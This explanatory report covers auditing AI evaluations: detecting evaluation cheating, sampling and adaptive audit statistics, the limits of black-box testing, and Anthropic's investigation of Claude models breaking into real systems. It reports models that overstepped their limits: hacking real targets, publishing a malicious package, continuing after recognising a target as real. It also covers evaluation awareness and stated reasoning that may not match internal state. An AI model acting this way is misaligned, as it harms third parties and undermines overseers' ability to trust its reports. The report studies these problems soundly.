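Anthropic also tested filters built for other purposes. Its cybersecurity classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript and would have blocked all three attacks. But they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, while they were still doing the exercise as intended, so they can't separate a violation from ordinary work in a hacking test. The filter in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, would have denied 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those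 by the research model. Anthropic suggests this was because the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the filter is instructed not to block.

Three transcripts are too few to establish a general detection rate, and Anthropic chose them because it already knew they contained violations. Anthropic also says it couldn't check all the verdicts of the AI graders it used in its wider investigation. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually err in the same direction in both conditions. By that standard, the rise from 1% to 50% is more informative than either figure alone.

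### CAISI's method

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in November 2025, describes how people and AI reviewers can share the work. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. It warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour and uses language models to read the transcripts instead. It developed its system as follows:

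1. It began with deliberately oversensitive reviewers. They might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the intended one.
2. People checked the flagged transcripts and refined the criteria. The reviewer model gave the number of each suspicious message so that a person could find it quickly, and CAISI stored the human verdicts to test later versions.
3. Several models reviewed the same transcripts independently. Where they disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule. The final system still combines their scores, which reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.
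4. The reviewers received information that they had struggled to infer, such as whether the agent had succeeded and how the task's author expected it to be solved.
5. For each benchmark, CAISI wrote examples of behaviour that the reviewers should flag and behaviour that they shouldn't.

It makes sense to start with oversensitive model reviewers because people can discard false alarms but won't see violations that no model flagged. For the same reason, CAISI's method doesn't by itself produce a detection rate, meaning the share of real violations it finds. CAISI reports that reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solutions and that clearer task rules reduced false alarms, but neither result establishes that rate. Combining several models may not help much either if they all tend to accept an agent's claim that it is in a simulation.

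Unclear rules had caused some of the false alarms. On *CVE-Bench*, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, the prompt had forbidden agents to look up any additional information about the flaw. But CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and study the affected program, as a human researcher would. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code.

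CAISI also found a difference in testbeds by reading other evaluators' published transcripts. It had been running *SWE-bench Verified*, the set of software faults, with internet access, while others had run it offline. The benchmark's documentation hadn't clearly specified either setting.

When reviewers confirm that an agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide what to do with the score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if they are rare, or having the scorer mark them as failures if they are common. Suppose the repair agent succeeded in 61 of 100 runs and cheated in three of those 61. Discarding the three gives 58 out of 97, or 59.8%, while counting them as failures gives 58%. The difference is small here, but evaluators should choose the rule before they see the scores.

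### Targeted search and random sampling

A targeted search is much better at finding rare violations that leave a known sign. It found three incidents in a day, while a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all three. It is the right place to start if victims may need a warning. But it can find only what its designers thought to look for, and reviewers can't tell from the number of violations it finds how many it missed.

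A random sample of runs can reveal problems that nobody expected, and reviewers can use it to estimate how common they are. They can also use it to measure how well a targeted search worked. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and people confirm that 40 of those contain violations. They then read a random 500 of the other 9,800 and find one more. At that rate, the AI reviewer would have missed about 20 runs with violations, so it probably found about 40 of 60, or 67%.

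That estimate is very uncertain. Finding one violation in 500 runs is consistent with anything from about 1 to 110 missed violations among the 9,800, so the detection rate could be between 27% and 98%. Reading more of the unflagged runs would narrow the range, but reviewers would spend most of their effort on clean transcripts.

Reviewers can estimate their detection rate with less work by planting transcripts that contain known violations, much as testers can plant faults before the first run. If a reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is roughly 78% to 97%. Unless the planted transcripts include concealment, the true rate may be lower for agents that try to hide what they have done, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did.

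In a reasonable plan for a large evaluation, reviewers would search every run for known signs of violations, read every flagged run, and read a random sample of the rest. The evaluator would use planted transcripts to test the reviewers. The evaluator should report the results of the targeted search separately from those of the random sample, because combining them would make violations look more common than they are.

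### Changing the sample as the evidence comes in

Auditors rarely keep to a fixed sample. They read a few transcripts, notice something odd, look for more of the same and stop when they are convinced. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. An auditor who repeats such a test after every run, and stops as soon as the result is significant, will eventually report a problem even if there isn't one.

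Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that stays valid when auditors work this way. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against a claim about the system. For a testbed, the claim could be "in every group that makes up at least 5% of the runs, at least 90% of the runs conform". The auditor chooses a group that looks suspicious, such as runs in which the target went offline, and examines one run from it at random. The auditor then multiplies the money by this ratio:

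(probability of the result if 70% conform) / (probability of the result if 90% conform)

A violating run multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a conforming run multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The 70% is the auditor's guess at the group's conformance rate. A poor guess makes the test slower but doesn't invalidate it.

If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can reject the claim as soon as the money reaches 20 units. Three violations and one conforming run are enough, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.78 is about 21. The auditor may switch groups or stop at any time, but may not pick a transcript because it already looks bad, since the calculation assumes a random draw from within the group.

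Zhou and colleagues also tested versions that adjust the guess as results arrive and allow for a period when the auditor is still learning where to look. In simulations with science questions, they gave a system a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 observations to detect it. An automated auditor that had to find the weakness itself needed more, but did much better than sampling plans fixed in advance.

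Passing a system is harder than failing it. The auditor first sets a budget for finding a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the budget runs out, a valid test can pass a system with a probability no higher than the test's permitted error rate. After that, the auditor can begin a separate bet that the groups they are choosing meet the standard. Winning that bet shows that this auditor's strategy failed to find a weakness. It is evidence that the system has none only if the strategy would eventually have found any weakness that existed. In the simulations, the fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness because they were poor at looking for it.

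The method doesn't solve the problem of very rare violations. The experiments looked for weak groups that made up at least 5% of the cases. In Anthropic's first search, 5% would have been about 7,000 runs, but only six runs were violations. A constraint such as "no connection to an outside address" also permits no violations, so one confirmed connection is enough to show a breach without any statistics. The method is more useful for constraints that tolerate some errors. In the repair testbed, an auditor could use it to check whether the scorer judges at least 90% of repairs correctly in every programming language, concentrating on the languages where the first few verdicts looked wrong.

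## Judging a system whose internal state cannot be read

A reviewer could read all 100 transcripts of the repair testbed without error and still not know whether constraint 6 held, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The evidence would be in the model's internal state, which consists of its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes).

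Developers rarely let outsiders see a model's internal state. Anyone who does see it still has billions of numbers and no established way to translate them into a sentence such as "the model thinks this is a test". Anthropic can examine every weight and activation in its own models, but in September 2026 it had to weaken a claim it had made in July about what those models believed.

### What tests from outside can prove

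In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input moves the machine from one state to the next. Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows nothing about it beforehand.

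Suppose an experimenter gives machine A 1,000 inputs. Another machine, B, could count its inputs, behave exactly like A for the first 1,000, and do something different on the next one. The experimenter can't tell A from B by these results, and for any longer experiment there could be a B that counts further. Ordinary software can behave this way too. In a tutorial on software testing, Peleska (2008) gives the example of a hidden counter that overflows.

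Knowing the machine's design helps the experimenter a great deal. Moore proved that if outside tests can distinguish all n of a machine's states, an experimenter who knows its design but not its current state can determine which state it ends in with an experiment of n(n − 1)/2 inputs. For ten states, that is 45 inputs.

Chow (1978) showed in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* that a tester can check a machine without knowing its full internal design. If the tester knows how the machine should behave and can put an upper limit on its number of states, a finite set of tests can guarantee that it behaves correctly. His example is a program that reads code one character at a time and prints the comments, which begin with `/*` and end with `*/`.

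| State | Response to `/` | Response to `*` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside a comment | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| 2. Outside a comment, just after `/` | Ignore it | Empty the store, ready for a comment |
| 3. Inside a comment | Store it | Store it |
| 4. Inside a comment, just after `*` | Delete the stored `*` and print the comment | Store it |

No two rows are the same, so a tester can identify the program's state from its responses to `/` and `*`. Chow's procedure, the W-method, uses this as follows:

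1. Write input sequences that reach every state and try every kind of input from it. With three kinds of input (`/`, `*` and any other character), this takes 13 sequences, counting the empty one.
2. Run each sequence twice from the start, adding `/` the first time and `*` the second. This makes 26 tests.
3. Compare the responses with the specification.

By adding a character, the tester finds faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the program has read `/**` and then reads an `x`. It should return to state 3, but a fault keeps it in state 4. It still stores the `x` correctly, so a test that stops there passes. If the tester adds `/`, the faulty program prints the comment too early.

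Chow checked designs on paper, while Mathur's textbook applies such tests to finished software. If the software has at most four states and always responds the same way to the same input in the same state, passing all 26 tests proves that it handles every input sequence correctly.

If the software might have extra states, the tester has to insert further inputs between steps 1 and 2. With q possible inputs and k extra states, the number of intermediate sequences is:

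1 + q + q² + … + qᵏ

With ten possible inputs, a tester needs 111 intermediate sequences to allow for two extra states and 1,111,111 to allow for six. The tester has to combine each one with every sequence from step 1 and every added character from step 2. Even the comment printer would need up to 338 tests if it might have two extra states.

Chow tried the method by hand on three real designs. The versions he analysed had between 5 and 11 states and needed between 48 and about 400 tests. In a process-control system, he found an error that a tester could miss even after trying every transition. He assumed that none of the three had extra states. The tester has to estimate the maximum number of extra states, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

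No realistic limit on the number of states is low enough to test a language model this way. Computer hardware is finite, so every program has a finite number of states, but Peleska points out that the number is far too large for this kind of testing. A language model's next word depends on all the text before it. With 100,000 possible tokens and texts of up to 200,000 tokens, the number of possible texts has about a million digits, and each text could put the model in a different state. Allowing for just two extra states would require about ten billion intermediate sequences. The tester would also need to know the correct response to each test, which no specification for a language model provides.

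Even a complete set of tests would not settle whether constraint 6 is met. The W-method treats two internal conditions as the same state if they always lead to the same outputs. If a model's recognition of a test never affected anything it wrote or did, no outside test could detect it.

The method is more useful for the simple parts of a testbed, such as the code that moves a run from "working" to "submitted" to "scored". The builders can count the states by reading the code, and a tester can then prove that no sequence of actions lets the agent change a repair after submitting it.

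### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column below applies them to constraint 6.

| Access | What the reviewer gets | Use for constraint 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to choose inputs and see outputs | Look for statements about being tested, and compare behaviour with and without signs of a test |
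| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | See how likely the model was to mention a test when it did not |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | Search the activations for signs of recognition |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Check whether training used similar tests or discouraged the model from mentioning them |

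They also describe "de facto white-box" access, where reviewers run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, since no finite number of queries gives a guarantee without further assumptions. They use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views, to show what white-box access adds. A reviewer with only black-box access can just collect examples of answers to conservative and liberal users, while white-box access lets the reviewer train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal representations. If the classifier can't predict them, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

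The equivalent for constraint 6 would be a classifier built to distinguish the model's activations during tests from those during ordinary work. It would probably succeed just because test tasks and ordinary tasks contain different text. Success would also show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Failure would be more informative, but a better classifier might still succeed.

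*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system and carries less risk than deeper access. It also works whatever the system's internal design, which is useful because a method for reading one model's activations may not work on the next. But the paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, which is false for a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Constraint 6 is meant to exclude this case.

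The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that querying a system is useful, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs stronger access. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, saying there would always be better ways than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

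In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) tie the access auditors need to how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but not the possibility that an honest company misunderstands its own model.

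### Anthropic's two accounts of what its models believed

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into real systems while believing they were part of a simulation. It called this belief arguably reasonable, because the prompts had told the models they had no internet access. It therefore considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own conduct. But Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as real and continued anyway.

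In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, but it does not claim that they secretly knew the truth. It reached this view by applying four methods to the three incidents from the July report.

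**Reading the stated reasoning.** While trying to register with PyPI, the public store of Python packages, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that a security check "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it said it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. To find out whether the model could recognise evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool result from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be such evidence. In the original run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

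This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the run. Bias may not explain all of the difference, because the copies saw none of the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model was making spontaneous remarks.

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions.

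Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. This shows what the model might have said if interrupted. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing a malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. That rate had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the software replaced earlier parts of the transcript with a summary, so the model's answers depended on more than the evidence it had gathered.

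Other influences were smaller. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. Anthropic concludes that some of these contradictory answers can't be honest reports of belief. The questioning may instead have changed the belief.

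The wording of a question can also produce the answer. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. The model may have reconsidered, but a model inclined to agree with a sceptical questioner would give the same answer.

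Anthropic changed one part of a transcript, ran the model again from that point and used an AI grader to check what the model did. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the environment's responses.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | It said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but continued to act outside the sandbox in about 45% either way |
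| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | None; replayed from where it had recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It never stopped |
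| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a domain record showing an established business | It acted against the target in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted against the target |

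These experiments provide evidence about what caused the behaviour, and a model's own explanation can't reliably do that. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission but not to signs that its target was real. As the evidence got stronger, Mythos 5's writing changed long before its actions did.

The replays also undermine a hopeful comparison in the July report, which noted that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real target. In most replays it carried on. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would have been about 43%. If its decisions across sets were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is more likely.

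In another test, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It seems to have been inclined to continue what it was already doing, which may also have affected how it interpreted new evidence.

A replay shows what a model tends to do after reading a given text, not what happened inside it during the original run. The earlier harmful actions remain in the transcript and may make the model more likely to take similar ones. An inserted line may also look out of place, and the model could treat it as another sign of a simulation.

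Anthropic used two tools to examine activations. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in a collection of text.

Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoders produced text indicating that the environment was real, even though the model had written nothing of the kind nearby. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own but weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

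The autoencoders can produce false explanations, so interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often they produce the same signal when the environment really is simulated. Their output also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing", but Anthropic notes that this may only paraphrase those answers, in which the model argued that its surroundings were simulated.

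Anthropic still trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This trust is a little surprising after the July mistake, since both depend on what the model says about itself. The revised account is more convincing because replays and activations both support it, and neither depends on the model's description of itself.

The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The word could refer to what the model says, what it acts on or what its activations represent, and for Mythos 5 these did not always match. Auditors would be clearer if they reported what they measured. Another reviewer can check "the model wrote that the target might be real and continued" against the transcript, while "the model believed that the target was simulated" is an interpretation.

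### Whether an auditor can check a constraint on belief

The argument that an auditor can't confirm constraint 6 has four premises.

1. The constraint is about the model's internal state, not about what it writes or does.
2. An auditor can report that a constraint held only if a violation would have made a difference to the records.
3. A model that recognises a test, says nothing about it and works as usual leaves the same transcript and logs as a model that doesn't recognise it.
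4. The model's activations might differ, but nobody has a validated method for telling which differences amount to recognition.

If all four are true, no auditor can report that constraint 6 held.

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that a belief is only a tendency to speak and act in certain ways. On that view, a model that would never speak or act as though it were under test doesn't recognise the test. But the auditor would then need to know how the model would behave in every situation, including untested ones, and Moore's result shows that a finite number of tests can't establish that without further assumptions.

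The fourth premise may become false as methods improve. To validate a tool for detecting recognition, researchers would need runs in which they already knew whether the model had recognised the test. They could create some by telling the model that it was being tested, but a tool that works on those runs may only detect that the prompt mentioned a test, and could miss a suspicion that the model formed on its own.

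The conclusion is also one-sided, because a statement by the model that it is being tested would still be strong evidence that the testbed fails the constraint. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, however. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic doubts that this fully reflected its internal state.

One reply to the argument is that indirect evidence can still change how confident a reviewer should be. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the repair agent recognises the tests. If agents that recognise the tests mention them in 60% of runs, and other agents never do, one transcript with no mention of them lowers the probability to 29%. If the rate is 10% instead of 60%, the probability falls only to 47%.

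A transcript that doesn't mention a test is informative only if the reviewer knows roughly how often the model mentions tests it recognises. Reading more transcripts is of limited help, because a model that has learned not to mention tests won't mention them in any transcript. A reviewer can get better evidence by combining methods with different weaknesses, such as follow-up questions and replays. That evidence can justify saying that the model probably didn't recognise the test, but not that the constraint held.

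Another reply is to replace the constraint with one that an auditor can check. Each possible replacement supports a different claim.

| Replacement for constraint 6 | What the auditor checks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No transcript contains a statement that the model is under test | Every transcript | The model recognised the test but did not say so |
| The prompt and environment contain none of the signs of a test on an agreed list | The prompt, files and settings | The model noticed some other sign, or assumed that it was in a test |
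| Adding or removing signs of a test changes the success rate by no more than five percentage points | Two sets of runs | The model recognised the test in both sets |

A developer could satisfy the first replacement by training the model never to mention tests, which would make the problem harder to detect.

Making the test environment more realistic is useful, but even a perfectly realistic one may not convince a model that it is real. Mythos 5 treated the correct date, in 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this, because many training environments are simulations and models may learn to assume that they are in one.

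The third version is the best choice for the repair testbed because it measures any difference in a model's behaviour when it recognises the test, which was the original worry. However, it needs many runs. With 100 runs in each set and a success rate of about 61%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 13.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 730 runs in each set, and showing that the difference is below five points would take even more.

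It is less useful for safety tests, where a model might recognise both versions and behave well in both. A model can also recognise a test and behave badly. When Anthropic built simulated versions of the break-ins, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. An evaluator therefore can't use these results to determine how either model would treat systems it believed were real.

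Whichever replacement the author chooses, the specification should keep the original sentence as an unverified assumption. Otherwise readers may take "no transcript mentions a test" to mean that the model didn't know it was being tested.

### Studying the model or constraining its environment

Auditors can check some constraints without knowing the model's internal state. A gateway that blocks outside connections works the same way whether the model represents the internet as real, simulated or absent, and an auditor can test it by attempting a connection. When the goal is to prevent harm during an experiment, this test gives much better evidence than any current reading of the model's activations.

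Isolation doesn't help predict what the model will do after release, when customers give it internet access and real accounts. It may also fail if the model can defeat the sandbox. Anthropic accepts that any layer of protection will sometimes fail and says that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail.

The argument for access to internals is strongest here. According to Casper and colleagues, understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure won't occur, whereas queries can only reveal failures that do. They also describe tests that directly change a model's internal representations, since some failures are easier to find this way than by searching for an input that triggers them.

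Information about training can be just as valuable, because it can reveal decisions that no outsider could learn about by querying the model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some early environments meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for instance by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and the company released that one. Anthropic now thinks leaving those environments out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

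Even with all of this access, Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. An outside reviewer with the same access should expect similar difficulty. Outside access could still help, because a reviewer with no stake in the July account might have questioned it sooner.

The methods that most changed Anthropic's account, follow-up questions and replays, didn't require reading activations. The researchers needed complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and the ability to restart the same version of the model from an edited transcript. Ordinary customers don't get this access, but a developer can provide it without revealing the weights. In July, Anthropic said the METR review it was discussing would include "sampling access to the relevant models", which would let METR run experiments of this kind. For a reviewer who can negotiate only one addition to black-box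 access, this kind of access is probably the most useful.
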